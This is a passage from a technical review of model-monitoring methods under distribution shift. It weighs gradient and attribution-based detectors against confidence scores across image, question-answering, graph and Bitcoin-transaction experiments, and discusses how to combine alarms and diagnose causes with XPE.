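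Huang and colleagues derived this formula themselves and presented the score's use of two sources of information as a strength. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022), Igoe, Chung and colleagues used the formula to argue that the gradients are unnecessary. They tested the factors separately, first on six pairings of handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, and then on ImageNet. The table shows average AUROCs.

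| Score | Small image tasks | ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.932 | 0.792 |
| Energy | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| GradNorm | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| GradNorm's output factor alone | **0.935** | 0.816 |
| Energy × size of last hidden layer | 0.896 | **0.879** |

On the small tasks, the output factor alone beat the full score, which fell to 0.892 when it used gradients from every layer. On ImageNet, the size of the hidden layer's activations helped, but multiplying it by energy worked better than GradNorm on all four sets of unfamiliar images. The features contain information that the softmax output lacks, and an operator can get it from an ordinary forward pass.

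Igoe and colleagues also tested a popular explanation for why gradient scores work, that a network would have to change its inner features more to learn an unfamiliar image. They designed a score that should improve with gradients from all layers if this were true. The score's AUROC was 0.787 with all layers and 0.925 with the last layer alone.

GradNorm has not performed well on other networks. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.817 on a ResNet-50 but 0.518 on a ViT-B/16 and 0.393 on a Swin-B, which is worse than chance (0.5). Its average over five networks was 0.587, against 0.792 for MSP and 0.806 for energy.

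### Whether the objection applies to GAIA

The objection by Igoe and colleagues applies to half of GAIA-A. The output part of GAIA-A uses the summed log-probabilities of all classes, and

$$\sum_k \log p_k = -K\times(\text{GradNorm's divergence}) + \text{constant}.$$

Its gradient with respect to logit k is $1-Kp_k$. If the last feature map reaches the logits through averaging and one linear layer, as in many image networks, the output part depends on the image only through the softmax probabilities, which makes it another form of confidence score.

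GAIA's ablation on ImageNet shows how much each part contributes:

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 0.793 | 0.770 |
| Energy | 0.827 | 0.710 |
| Average gradients for the predicted class only | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| GAIA-A, output part only | 0.845 | 0.670 |
| GAIA-A, inner part only | 0.846 | 0.567 |
| GAIA-A, both parts | **0.919** | **0.374** |

The inner part adds a lot to the output part, so GAIA-A captures more than the network's confidence. But the score in the third row, which is the closest to an ordinary attribution because it explains the predicted class, has a lower AUROC than MSP. The inner part measures how sensitive one layer is to another and does not explain a prediction.

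The GradNorm formula does not apply to GAIA-Z, because the gradients pass through many layers and do not split into two factors. A broader version of the objection might still apply. If most of the zeros come from inactive neurons, counting active neurons might work just as well, but GAIA does not test this. It does compare against ASH, which removes small activations and recomputes the logits without gradients. On ImageNet, ASH had an FPR95 of 0.322, better than both GAIA scores, although GAIA notes that ASH needs careful tuning. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-34, GAIA-Z did better, with 0.033 against 0.264 for ASH.

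The image results therefore support a weaker version of premise 4. A network's inner layers contain information about unfamiliar images that its confidence scores do not, but there is little evidence that an operator needs attributions to extract it.

### New classes or wrong predictions

These benchmarks measure novelty detection, the task of identifying images unlike the training data. An operator worried about harm needs error detection, which means identifying wrong predictions. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, call this out-of-model-scope detection and argue that researchers should judge monitors by it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard, under which a good monitor accepts correct predictions and rejects incorrect ones, however familiar the input is.

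The difference can be large. Suppose a classifier receives the following images:

| Images | Number | Wrong predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar photos | 1,000 | 80 |
| Familiar classes photographed in fog | 200 | 40 |
| New classes | 100 | 100 |

A perfect novelty detector flags the 300 images in the last two rows. It catches 140 of the 220 errors, and its other 160 alarms are for correct predictions. A perfect detector of new classes flags only the last 100 images and misses 120 errors.

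The benchmarks for GAIA and GradNorm include only the first and last rows. Every prediction on a new class is wrong, so catching those images prevents errors. But the benchmarks count the 80 misclassified familiar photos as images to accept, so flagging them worsens a detector's score. In experiments on popular datasets, Guérin and colleagues found that very good novelty detection results can give a false impression of safety and do not identify the monitor that catches the most errors.

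The missing middle row matters too. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that for most applications it is unrealistic to assume that only new classes cause failures. Lending has no new classes, because every borrower either repays or defaults. The harmful shifts in the earlier lending examples all kept these two classes, so a benchmark of new classes cannot show whether a detector would have caught them.

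Many scores that beat MSP at finding unfamiliar inputs are worse than MSP at finding the classifier's errors. GAIA's experiments do not measure error detection, so its advantage in finding new classes may not extend to finding errors.

#### What the network never learned

A classifier can fail to distinguish a new class from a known one because it learns only what separates the classes it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped, and a standard score based on distances between features had an AUROC of only 0.537.

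This problem can also affect attributions. The gradients at a layer depend only on the values in that layer and the fixed weights above it. If images of a dog and a cat produce the same values there, their gradients are the same, and no attribution score for that layer can separate them. Their values may still differ at earlier layers, but in GAIA's ablation those layers were much worse for detecting unfamiliar images.

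Li and colleagues also found that the most useful features depend on the unfamiliar data. Keeping only the best directions in feature space raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the directions that worked best for one dataset made detection worse on others.

#### Recognizing the dataset

A detector can also do well by recognizing which collection an image came from, because photos from different collections can differ in resolution, framing and compression regardless of what they show. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) traces one inflated gain in detection to this effect.

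*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) makes detection harder by taking its unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set. Across eight classifiers, AUROC ranged from 0.717 to 0.757 for MSP and from 0.689 to 0.792 for energy. The lowest FPR95 for any of 21 detectors on any classifier was 0.644, so even the best detector accepted almost two-thirds of the unfamiliar images.

#### Images designed to fool the model

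Adversarial images are a better test of confident errors, because an attacker changes them slightly to make the model give a wrong answer. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) tested six kinds of attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. MSP was close to chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.60, while a detector that used the size of the gradients in each layer reached 0.90 to 0.98.

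However, the gradients were with respect to the network's weights, so they do not show which features mattered. The detector also learned from labeled examples of normal and attacked images, while MSP used no such examples. A follow-up, *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), reports improvements over earlier methods of up to 2.7 AUROC points for unfamiliar images, 19.8 for adversarial images and 35.6 for corrupted ones. This suggests that gradients help most with problems other than new classes, at least when examples of the problem are available for training.

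### Predicting wrong answers in text

Ye and Durrett (2021), in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, tested premise 4 on errors directly. They used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which they had trained on SQuAD, a dataset of questions with answers in a short Wikipedia passage. They then gave it questions from three new domains:

- **SQuAD-Adv** adds a sentence to each passage that resembles the question but contains a false answer.
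- **TriviaQA** uses text from web pages.
- **HotpotQA** includes questions that take several steps of reasoning.

A second model predicted whether each answer was right. It worked as follows:

1. Use LIME or SHAP to calculate an attribution for each word in the question and passage.
2. Add up the attributions by part of speech and location. One total might cover all proper nouns in the question, for example.
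3. Combine these totals with the model's top five probabilities, the lengths of the passage and answer, and the same word categories without attributions.
4. Train a random forest on 500 labeled examples from the new domain to predict whether the answer is right.

The idea behind step 2 is that a model that ignores the names in a question is more likely to get the answer wrong.

#### The gain over confidence

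Ye and Durrett sorted the answers from most to least trusted and measured their average F1 score as the model answered a growing share of the questions. F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The table shows the area under the curve of average F1 against the share of questions answered, where higher is better.

| New domain | MSP | Step 3 without attributions | With LIME attributions |
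| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD-Adv | 70.9 | 77.4 | **83.9** |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | **78.7** |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | **78.2** |

The full method beat MSP by 13.0, 2.0 and 2.5 points, but the second model used 500 labels from the new domain and MSP used none. The method in the middle column is a fairer baseline because it used the same labels and lacked only the attributions. Adding attributions improved on it by about 6.5, 1.1 and 1.6 points. SHAP did slightly worse than LIME in all three domains.

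The gain was largest on SQuAD-Adv, where the false answer resembles a real one and the passages look much like ordinary SQuAD passages. When the model answered only the quarter of questions with the highest confidence scores, its average F1 score was 72.4 with MSP, 82.9 without attributions and 92.3 with them. The last figure matches the model's overall score on the original SQuAD questions.

Ye and Durrett also tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using two related tasks. On one of them, QNLI, the area rose from 41.2 with MSP to 82.6 with the full method, and removing attributions lowered it only to 82.0. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so predicting whether the model is right amounts to solving the task, which the second model had mostly learned to do from its labels.

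#### The labels it needs

With 100 labels instead of 500, the full method still beat MSP, by 7.8 points on SQuAD-Adv, 0.5 on TriviaQA and 0.8 on HotpotQA. But an operator with 100 randomly chosen labels can also measure the model's accuracy directly, with a standard error of about five percentage points, or about two with 500 labels. That is often precise enough to tell whether a shift is harmful, so the attributions are mainly useful here for deciding which answers to withhold.

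An operator without new labels could train the second model on an earlier shift and apply it to the new one. This worked between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where the full method beat MSP by 1.2 or 1.3 points in either direction. It failed between SQuAD-Adv and the others, where attribution patterns that indicated errors under one shift were misleading under another. For example, a second model trained on SQuAD-Adv scored 71.4 on HotpotQA, 4.3 points below MSP.

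The results were better when the data also included SQuAD questions. Ye and Durrett trained the second model on a mix of SQuAD and one new domain, then tested it on a mix of SQuAD and a different new domain. The full method beat MSP by 3.0 to 6.7 points in all six combinations, and beat the version without attributions by 0.5 to 6.6 points. Part of this gain may come from novelty detection. The question-answering model is right much more often on SQuAD, so ranking SQuAD questions above new-domain ones improves the score even if the attributions cannot identify errors within either group.

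This is the best evidence here for premise 4, because attributions improved error prediction under a shift for which the operator had no labels. The method still required labels from another shift, and the result applies to a mix of familiar and unfamiliar questions. RoBERTa picks its answers out of a passage, so the result may not hold for current language models that write answers freely.

#### Retraining as an alternative

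An operator who can retrain the model may do better to use 500 labels for that. Ye and Durrett used them to train the question-answering model further, then ranked its answers by MSP. The area was 92.7 on SQuAD-Adv and 82.5 on HotpotQA, well above the 83.9 and 78.2 with attributions. On TriviaQA, attributions were slightly better, at 78.7 against 77.6.

Attributions are therefore most useful for a model that the operator cannot retrain, such as one that another company runs. LIME and SHAP must run the model many times to explain a single answer, which can be expensive if the company charges for each run.

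## Whether attributions change before the model fails

An attribution alarm could be useful if it came sooner than a confidence alarm, even if it were no better at separating harmful shifts from harmless ones. Lead time is the time between a detector's alarm and when measured harm begins. If the alarm comes at step 60 and harm begins at step 75, the lead time is 15 steps. If harm begins before the alarm, the lead time is negative.

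Claims of early warning often use a weaker standard. Solozobov, for example, describes a model's uncertainty as rising before labels confirm that the model has degraded. Labels in lending arrive so late that an alarm could meet this standard a year after the harm began.

An earlier change in attributions is not necessarily a warning. Duckworth and colleagues found an early peak in the importance of breathing rate, but it may have been due to flu.

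*Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, by Szandala and Raczkowski, measures when attributions and predictive uncertainty change relative to the same onset of harm. They note that earlier studies of attribution monitoring did not examine whether the alarm came before the model failed.

### A model with a fallback

If a model can recognize a positive case from either of two patterns, A and B, its attributions may shift to B when A erodes, while its prediction stays correct. If B later erodes too, the prediction fails, so an alarm that responds to the shift in attributions can come before the failure.

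A small example with Shapley values shows the effect. The model outputs 1 if either of two patterns is present and 0 otherwise, and the background set contains neither pattern.

| Patterns present | Prediction | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Losing A changes both attributions but leaves the output, and any confidence score computed from it, exactly the same.

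Szandala and Raczkowski checked this sequence in a model that classifies graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by links. The attributions changed one or two steps after pattern A stopped being useful. Accuracy fell a median of 33 steps after A stopped being useful, and at most one step after the last pattern vanished. If both patterns vanish together, there is no such gap, so an early alarm is impossible.

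### Conformal coverage as a measure of harm

The main experiments measure harm by conformal coverage instead of accuracy. Split-conformal prediction gives each input a set of classes that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90 percent:

1. For each input in a labeled calibration set, subtract the probability of the correct class from 1. The result is the input's score.
2. Choose a threshold q so that about 90 percent of these scores are no higher than q.
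3. For a new input, include every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

If q is 0.8 and the model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to three classes, the set contains the first two. Coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the correct class. It should be at least 90 percent on average while the data distribution stays the same, but a shift can lower it. Measuring it requires labels, so the researchers used it only to judge the alarms.

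Coverage can fall before the model starts making more mistakes. The median q in the main experiments was 0.018, so a set included the correct class only if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.982. For example, a correct prediction with a probability of 0.97 counted as a coverage failure.

This problem is worse when the model is very confident. When nearly all the calibration scores were close to zero, coverage fell by as much as 53 percentage points after harmless changes. Szandala and Raczkowski therefore made some of their synthetic graphs harder to classify, which raised q. Coverage was still unstable in 7 of 30 harmless runs.

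### Attributions for changing graphs

The monitored model came with a second network trained to score each link's importance to the prediction between 0 and 1. These scores are not Shapley values and do not add up to the prediction.

Attributions in graphs are also hard to compare over time, because the numbering of nodes is arbitrary. Renumbering the nodes changed a simple measure of attribution drift by 0.69, even though the graphs were the same. Szandala and Raczkowski eliminated this effect by grouping links into about ten roles according to how many connections the nodes at each end have.

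The mass channel measures how much total importance the main roles have lost, and the distribution channel measures how much the roles' shares of importance have changed. For example, if three roles start with importances of 6, 3 and 1 and the mass channel tracks the top two, it measures the loss from a starting total of 9.

| New importances | Loss in the mass channel | Change in the distribution channel |
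| --- | --- | --- |
| 3, 1.5, 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 3, 6, 1 | 0% | 0.3 |

The mass channel reflects missing links as well as changes in the model's reliance. When an important link disappears, its importance disappears too, however the model uses the remaining links. A variant corrects for this by dividing by the current number of links in each role. When nodes were gradually removed, the correction cut the median lead from 13 steps to 6.5, so about half of that lead may have come from the missing links.

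### Six kinds of drift and a control

The synthetic graphs had 25 nodes. A and B were densely connected groups of seven nodes, and 35 percent of the positive graphs contained only B. Each run had 130 steps with 64 graphs per step. The first 45 steps were for training and calibration, and the drift lasted from step 55 to step 115. In the gradual cases, A eroded during the first 40 percent of the drift and B during the last 40 percent.

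Szandala and Raczkowski recorded their predictions for six kinds of drift before running each kind 30 times. They also ran a control in which links unrelated to A and B became more common. They expected this control to harm the model without triggering the mass channel. The table shows median leads in steps.

| Change | Prediction | Mass channel | Both channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Links within A gradually disappear | Early alarm | +9 | +14.5 |
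| Nodes in A gradually disappear | Early alarm | +13 | +13 |
| Links within A gradually move to new nodes | Early alarm | **−14** | +8.5 |
| Nodes in A disappear while irrelevant links appear | Early alarm | +8 | +8 |
| A and B collapse together | No lead | −1 | 0 |
| Only irrelevant links appear (harmless) | No alarm | No alarm in 30 runs | 1 alarm in 10 new runs |
| Background links become more common (harmful) | No alarm | **No alarm in 30 runs** | Alarm in 29 of 30 runs |

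In 70 to 93 percent of runs in the four gradual cases, the two-channel monitor raised its alarm before coverage fell. The lead varied widely, and in the fourth row a quarter of the alarms came at least two steps late. Early alarms also appeared in smaller experiments with graphs of 50, 70 and 100 nodes, where the mass channel's median lead under node removal was 15.5 to 20.5 steps.

#### The failed prediction

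When links moved from A to new nodes, the mass channel raised its alarm 14 steps too late. The new links had the same role as the old ones, so the total importance of the role hardly changed. Defining the roles more finely or more coarsely did not help.

The researchers added the distribution channel after seeing this failure. With it, the alarm came early instead of late, but this is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. They set the channel's threshold using 20 harmless runs, and it then raised one false alarm in 10 other harmless runs.

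#### The harmful covariate shift

Coverage fell in all 30 runs of the control, but the mass channel raised no alarm in any of them, so an operator who used only this channel would have had no warning. The lack of alarms agrees with the proposed mechanism, because A and B remained intact and nothing would have caused the model to change which pattern it relied on.

The distribution channel did respond to the extra background links, which makes it more useful for detecting this kind of harm. However, an alarm from this channel does not show that the model has switched to a fallback.

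#### Longer transitions and longer leads

Across the 150 runs of the five harmful kinds of drift, the lead tended to be longer when coverage took longer to fall after the drift began (rank correlation 0.79). Szandala and Raczkowski take this as support for their mechanism.

Much of this correlation could arise from the calculation alone, because the transition length and the lead both depend on when coverage falls. Suppose the drift starts at step 55 and the alarm always comes at step 70. If coverage falls at step 80, the transition lasts 25 steps and the lead is 10. If it falls at step 100, the transition lasts 45 steps and the lead is 30. The correlation would be perfect even though the alarm time never changed.

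### Comparison with uncertainty and graph statistics

To compare detectors fairly, the researchers gave each one the lowest threshold that produced no alarms in the 30 harmless runs. Two baselines used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the two-sample test described earlier. One of them applied it to the number of links per node, which requires no model.

| Detector | Median lead over all 150 harmful runs | Runs of harmful covariate shift with an alarm |
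| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass channel | +3 | 0% |
| Both attribution channels | +5 | 93% |
| MMD on links per node | **+8** | **100%** |
| MMD on the model's internal features | 0 | 97% |

Simply counting links gave a longer median lead than the attributions did, and it caught the harmful covariate shift every time. However, it depended on a well-chosen threshold. At the default setting, it raised a false alarm in 87 percent of the harmless runs, while the mass channel raised none. An operator without examples of harmless change would struggle to choose the right threshold.

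Predictive uncertainty, measured as the average entropy of the model's outputs, did not give early warning at any threshold. Since the mass channel did raise early alarms, this shows that attributions can change while confidence still looks normal.

Measuring harm by coverage makes it hard for confidence to give an earlier warning. For a graph that the model classifies correctly, coverage fails as soon as the top probability drops below about 0.982. That drop is itself the fall in confidence, so there is little chance of confidence falling first. Timing the alarms against accuracy would make an early warning from uncertainty more likely, because probabilities can fall well before the predicted class changes.

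### Strong and weak fallbacks

If the mechanism is right, early alarms should be more common for models with a good fallback. Szandala and Raczkowski tested this by deleting A from the reference graphs and measuring how accurate each model remained. Of 30 models, 18 passed a 96 percent threshold they had set in advance.

Among those 18 models, the median lead was 29 steps when nodes disappeared, 20.5 when links disappeared, and 14 when irrelevant links also appeared. For the other 12, the median lead across these kinds of drift was −3.5 steps, and fewer than half of the alarms were early.

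The difference is large, but these 12 models still had some fallback. The typical model in the experiments kept an accuracy of about 96.4 percent without A, so the threshold separates stronger fallbacks from weaker ones. Node removal also gave early alarms in 28 of 30 runs, including all 18 models with a strong fallback and 10 of the 12 others. This may be because missing links directly affect the mass channel.

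A model's owner can run this test before deployment, but it requires labels and a good guess about which pattern will weaken. Both are easy to get in a synthetic experiment but may be very hard to get at a bank.

### The harmless case that is missing

An alarm raised before B starts to erode cannot depend on whether B will erode later. If the drift had stopped once A was gone, the data up to the alarm would have been the same and the alarm would still have gone off, but a model with a strong fallback would have stayed accurate.

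The experiments do not include the harmless change most likely to trigger the monitor, the loss of one pattern when the other is sufficient. In the harmless runs, both patterns stay intact and only irrelevant links change, so the low false-alarm rate does not cover this case.

The later harm also involves concept shift, because positive graphs kept their positive labels after losing both patterns. If the labels had been different, the same alarms would have been false, as with the harmless swap and its twin.

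An operator may still want to know that a model has lost one of its two sources of evidence, because any further loss will matter more. But the alarm then warns that the model is vulnerable, and how long it precedes a failure depends on when, or whether, something else goes wrong.

### Tests on Bitcoin transactions

Szandala and Raczkowski also used Elliptic, a dataset that includes legal and illegal Bitcoin transactions. The model classified each transaction using a graph of the transactions within two links of it.

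#### Drift added by the researchers

In one test, the researchers added drift to real data by gradually removing the best-connected neighbor from each graph, then giving illegal transactions the features of legal ones, as criminals might do to avoid detection. They measured harm by accuracy, because coverage had become meaningless. In 14 of 15 repetitions, the threshold for illegal transactions was so loose that the prediction sets almost never excluded that class.

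The mass channel raised an alarm during the first stage in all 15 repetitions. Accuracy fell measurably in 14 of them, a median of 27 steps after the alarm. The mass channel raised no false alarms in 15 controls without drift. MMD on links per node and the two-channel monitor had longer leads, of 32 and 30 steps, but each raised false alarms in 2 of the 15 controls. Both used thresholds not adjusted for these data.

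The missing harmless case matters even more here because all 15 alarms came during the first stage, before the researchers began to disguise the illegal transactions. The mass channel would have raised the same alarms without the second stage. The 27 steps mostly reflect the gap the researchers put between two separate changes, so they are not an estimate of how much warning a real fraud team would get.

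#### A real market shutdown

The dataset also contains a real event, the shutdown of a darknet market at time step 43. The researchers trained the model on steps 1 to 12, calibrated it on steps 13 to 25 and monitored it from step 26. Neither attribution channel raised an alarm in any of 15 repetitions, nor did a test on the share of transactions the model predicted to be illegal.

Overall coverage would have hidden the damage as well, because illegal transactions are a small minority.

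| Coverage with one threshold for all transactions | Calibration period | After the shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All transactions | 90.1% | 93.2% |
| Illegal transactions | 68.1% | 8.3% |

Szandala and Raczkowski attribute the miss to the sudden shutdown and to new illegal transactions that looked different from the old ones. The suddenness cannot be the full explanation. With a separate threshold for each class, coverage of illegal transactions collapsed in 14 of 15 repetitions, a median of three steps before the shutdown. Also, when A and B collapsed together in the synthetic test, the mass channel raised an alarm about one step late, whereas here it never raised one.

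The tests on real transactions also used labels to keep the proportion of illegal transactions the same in every batch. An operator without labels could not do this, and the researchers did not report how the attribution channels perform on ordinary batches.

### Beyond graphs

The fallback mechanism can also occur without graphs, as the Shapley example shows. A lending model that can use either salary or savings as evidence of low risk could behave the same way. However, the mechanism depends on the type of attribution. In a test with 10 runs, a gradient-based attribution method gave a median lead of 22 steps, close to the original method's 24.5. A method that scores links by whether deleting them changes the prediction was 7 steps late and never early.

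Models that combine images and text show a similar shift between sources of evidence. In *Which Modality Decides?*, Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026) gradually corrupted either the image or the text and found that attribution shifted to the intact one. Part of this result follows from their method, which must give the intact source all the attribution once the other is completely corrupted. They state that the shift does not show that the model stayed accurate, and they leave to future work whether such shifts appear before performance declines.

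Attributions can also change during training while accuracy stays high. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) added a word that gave away the answer to 80 percent of the training examples for two small language models. The models came to rely on this word while their accuracy on clean validation data remained high. The change in attributions revealed a weakness before it caused visible errors, but the models were still being trained, and the experiment did not measure when any later failure occurred.

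Evidence on naturally occurring gradual harm is scarce, and Szandala and Raczkowski say that early warning of it on real graphs remains untested. On tabular data, *FMMO* found that feature rankings can stay the same while errors rise, but it did not measure timing. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* followed a fixed anomaly detector through four consecutive periods of card transactions. The detector's F1 score for finding fraud fell from 0.27 to 0.20, while the top five features' share of total importance fell only from 0.18 to 0.17. Four periods are too few to show which changed first, but such a small change in importance share would be hard to use as an early warning.

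## Using both signals: false alarms and finding the cause

Running a confidence monitor and an attribution monitor together may catch more harmful shifts, but it will raise more false alarms. Attributions may also help explain why the confidence monitor raised an alarm.

### A fair comparison

A lender can compare detectors on past data, for which labels have since arrived:

1. Keep one model fixed and run every detector on the same batches, such as one per week.
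2. Use the labels to mark each batch as harmful or harmless, with a tolerance chosen in advance.
3. On some of the harmless batches, set each detector's threshold so that it flags 5 percent of them.
4. On the remaining batches, measure what share of harmful and harmless ones each detector flags.

The harmless batches should include ordinary changes, such as holidays and marketing campaigns.

Comparing detectors at their default settings can be misleading. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors for 30 simulated days on census income data that had not changed. With 50 rows a day, the population stability index raised a false alarm every day, while maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) averaged 0.4 false alarms over the 30 days. But MMD detected almost nothing when Singh shifted people's ages by up to 20 years.

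Step 4 needs separate batches because a threshold may not carry over to new data. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) set detectors to raise no false alarms on simulated data without drift, but one of them raised alarms in two of five new simulations without drift. Small samples make this worse. A 5 percent threshold based on one year of weekly batches depends on the two or three most unusual of the 52 weeks.

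### Either alarm or both

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 weeks are harmful and the other 950 are harmless. A confidence detector catches 80 percent of the harmful weeks, and an attribution detector catches 50 percent. Each raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the harmless weeks. The two detectors' alarms are independent among the harmful weeks and among the harmless weeks.

If the operator acts when either detector raises an alarm, the false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent, and the operator catches 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 90 percent of harmful weeks.

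| Rule | Harmful weeks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence alone | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| Attributions alone | 25 | 47.5 | 34% |
| Either one | 45 | 92.6 | 33% |
| Both | 20 | 2.4 | 89% |

Compared with confidence alone, the either-one rule catches 5 more harmful weeks but adds 45 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if catching a harmful week outweighs about nine false alarms. Requiring both signals avoids 45 false alarms but misses 20 more harmful weeks, so it makes sense if catching a harmful week is worth less than avoiding about 2.3 false alarms. This could be true when an alarm triggers a drastic response, such as taking the model offline.

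These rules have different false-alarm rates, so the table does not show which one uses the two signals best. Suppose each detector's reading follows a normal distribution with the same spread in harmful and harmless weeks. The operator then adjusts the thresholds so that every rule has an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent:

| Rule | False-alarm rate of each detector | Harmful weeks caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
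| Confidence alone | 5% | 80% |
| Either one | 2.5% | 82% |
| Both | 22.4% | 78% |
| Weighted sum of the two readings | Not applicable | 91% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the either-one rule gains only about 2 percentage points instead of 10. The weighted sum does much better because it uses how high each reading is, not just whether it crosses a threshold. But choosing good weights requires labeled examples of past harm.

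#### Overlapping false alarms

The two detectors' false alarms are probably not independent, because attributions add up to the prediction from which confidence is calculated. A holiday season, for example, could set off both. Suppose both detectors flag the same 4 percent of harmless weeks, and each flags another 1 percent by itself. Requiring both to flag a week then gives 38 false alarms and 20 correct ones, so 34 percent of alarms are correct. Accepting a flag from either gives 57 false alarms and 45 correct ones, so 44 percent are correct. An operator should therefore measure how often both detectors flag the same harmless batches before choosing a rule.

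A rule that raises an alarm when any one signal fires has a higher false-alarm rate as more signals are added. Four independent detectors, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, have a combined rate of 18.5 percent. *FMMO* combines its checks this way, and its monitor raised an alarm in every case, including harmless ones.

#### Sorting confidence alarms

An operator can also let confidence alone raise alarms and use attributions to decide which ones to investigate first. In the first example, confidence raises 87.5 alarms in 1,000 weeks:

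| Confidence alarms | Number | Share that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attributions have also shifted | 22.4 | 89% |
| Attributions look normal | 65.1 | 31% |

This keeps all 40 correct alarms and adds no false ones. It also saves computing time, because the operator calculates attributions only after a confidence alarm. However, it cannot catch a shift that leaves confidence unchanged, such as the harmful twin. The benefit also depends on the attribution detector separating harmful weeks from harmless ones better than chance, which is uncertain given the tabular evidence.

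### Why the cause matters

Attributions could still help diagnose the cause of an alarm even if they detected no additional harm. The right response depends on the cause, and different causes can look the same in the data.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, or because a software fault has replaced some users' activity with zeros. A real drop in listening may require retraining the model, while a software fault needs to be fixed.

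In Oda's simulations, retraining raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 percent after one concept shift, but only from 89.4 to 89.6 percent after a covariate shift, where retraining used 2,000 labels. Oda's method needs labels to identify concept shift, so a lender could not use it to distinguish the two kinds of shift soon after an alarm.

### Explanatory Performance Estimation

Decker and colleagues developed Explanatory Performance Estimation (XPE) to find the features through which a shift affects a model's performance. It needs no new labels:

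1. Match each new input to a reference input. Optimal transport chooses the pairs that minimize the total squared distance between them.
2. Assume that each new input has the same correct answer as its match.
3. Shift some of the features back by replacing their new values with those of the match, and calculate the model's loss. Repeat this for different groups of features.
4. Use Shapley values to divide the change in loss among the features.

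For a set K of features that keep their new values, the quantity that the Shapley values divide is

$$v(K)=\text{loss}\bigl(f(x^{\text{new}}_K,\;x^{\text{match}}_{\text{rest}}),\;y^{\text{match}}\bigr).$$

For example, take the earlier lending model, which predicts a default probability of 0.10 with neither risk factor, 0.20 with low income only, 0.30 with a late payment only and 0.60 with both. XPE matches a new applicant who has both to a past applicant who had neither and repaid. If the loss is the squared error, it is 0.01 for the match, 0.04 with low income only, 0.09 with a late payment only and 0.36 with both. The Shapley values are

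$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.04-0.01)+(0.36-0.09)\bigr]=0.15,$$

$$\phi_{\text{late}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.09-0.01)+(0.36-0.04)\bigr]=0.20.$$

They add up to the estimated increase in loss, 0.35. XPE explains the loss instead of the prediction, but its result depends on the borrowed label. If the new applicant later defaults, the actual loss is 0.16, not the estimated 0.36.

#### When the borrowed labels are right

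XPE assumes that the shift changes the inputs but not the correct answers. Dirt on a camera lens can meet this assumption, but a recession that makes people poorer usually does not. Decker and colleagues prove that if the probabilities of the correct answers change by at most ε in total variation, and the loss is at most 1, the estimated average loss is wrong by at most 2ε. This bound also requires the matching to recover how each input changed.

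XPE's estimate can be wrong when the assumption fails, as the harmless swap and its harmful twin show. In both cases, optimal transport would match each new input to a reference input that has the same prediction, with $x_1$ lower by 1 and $x_2$ higher by 1. XPE would therefore estimate no change in performance, which is right for the harmless swap but wrong for the harmful twin.

Leest and colleagues tested this way of borrowing labels on the music data. They estimated the model's F1 score, which combines the share of cancellations it catches with the share of its warnings that are right. The table shows the average error of each estimate.

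| What changed | Assume no change | Optimal transport | Reweight reference errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More users with low activity | 0.12 | 0.41 | **0.01** |
| A fault set half of the activity records to zero | 0.09 | **0.05** | 0.16 |
| Both | **0.06** | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Optimal transport worked well for the software fault, but when the users themselves changed, it did much worse than assuming no change. An operator therefore has to know that the cause is a data fault before trusting XPE, even though a diagnosis is partly meant to identify the cause.

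A variant called XPPE replaces the loss with the entropy of the model's output, so it does not need borrowed labels. It shows which features made the model less certain, which could help explain a confidence alarm. It would not explain errors the model makes with high confidence.

#### Results against plain attribution differences

Decker and colleagues compared both versions with a simpler method that calculates ordinary Shapley values for each new input and its match, then takes the absolute differences. In 32 image tests, they measured whether restoring the pixels that a method scored as important reduced the loss. In eight tests on tabular data, they replaced a quarter of one column's values with the column's average and measured whether that column's importance correlated with the change in loss. The table shows average correlations, where 1 is perfect.

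| Data | XPE | XPPE | Plain attribution differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corrupted images | **0.62** | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Tables with missing values | 0.11 | **0.17** | 0.00 |

XPE clearly worked better on images, where the corruptions did not change the correct answers. On tabular data, all the correlations were weak, and a single test accounts for about half of XPE's average. Good results on images therefore give a lender little reason to trust XPE's diagnoses.

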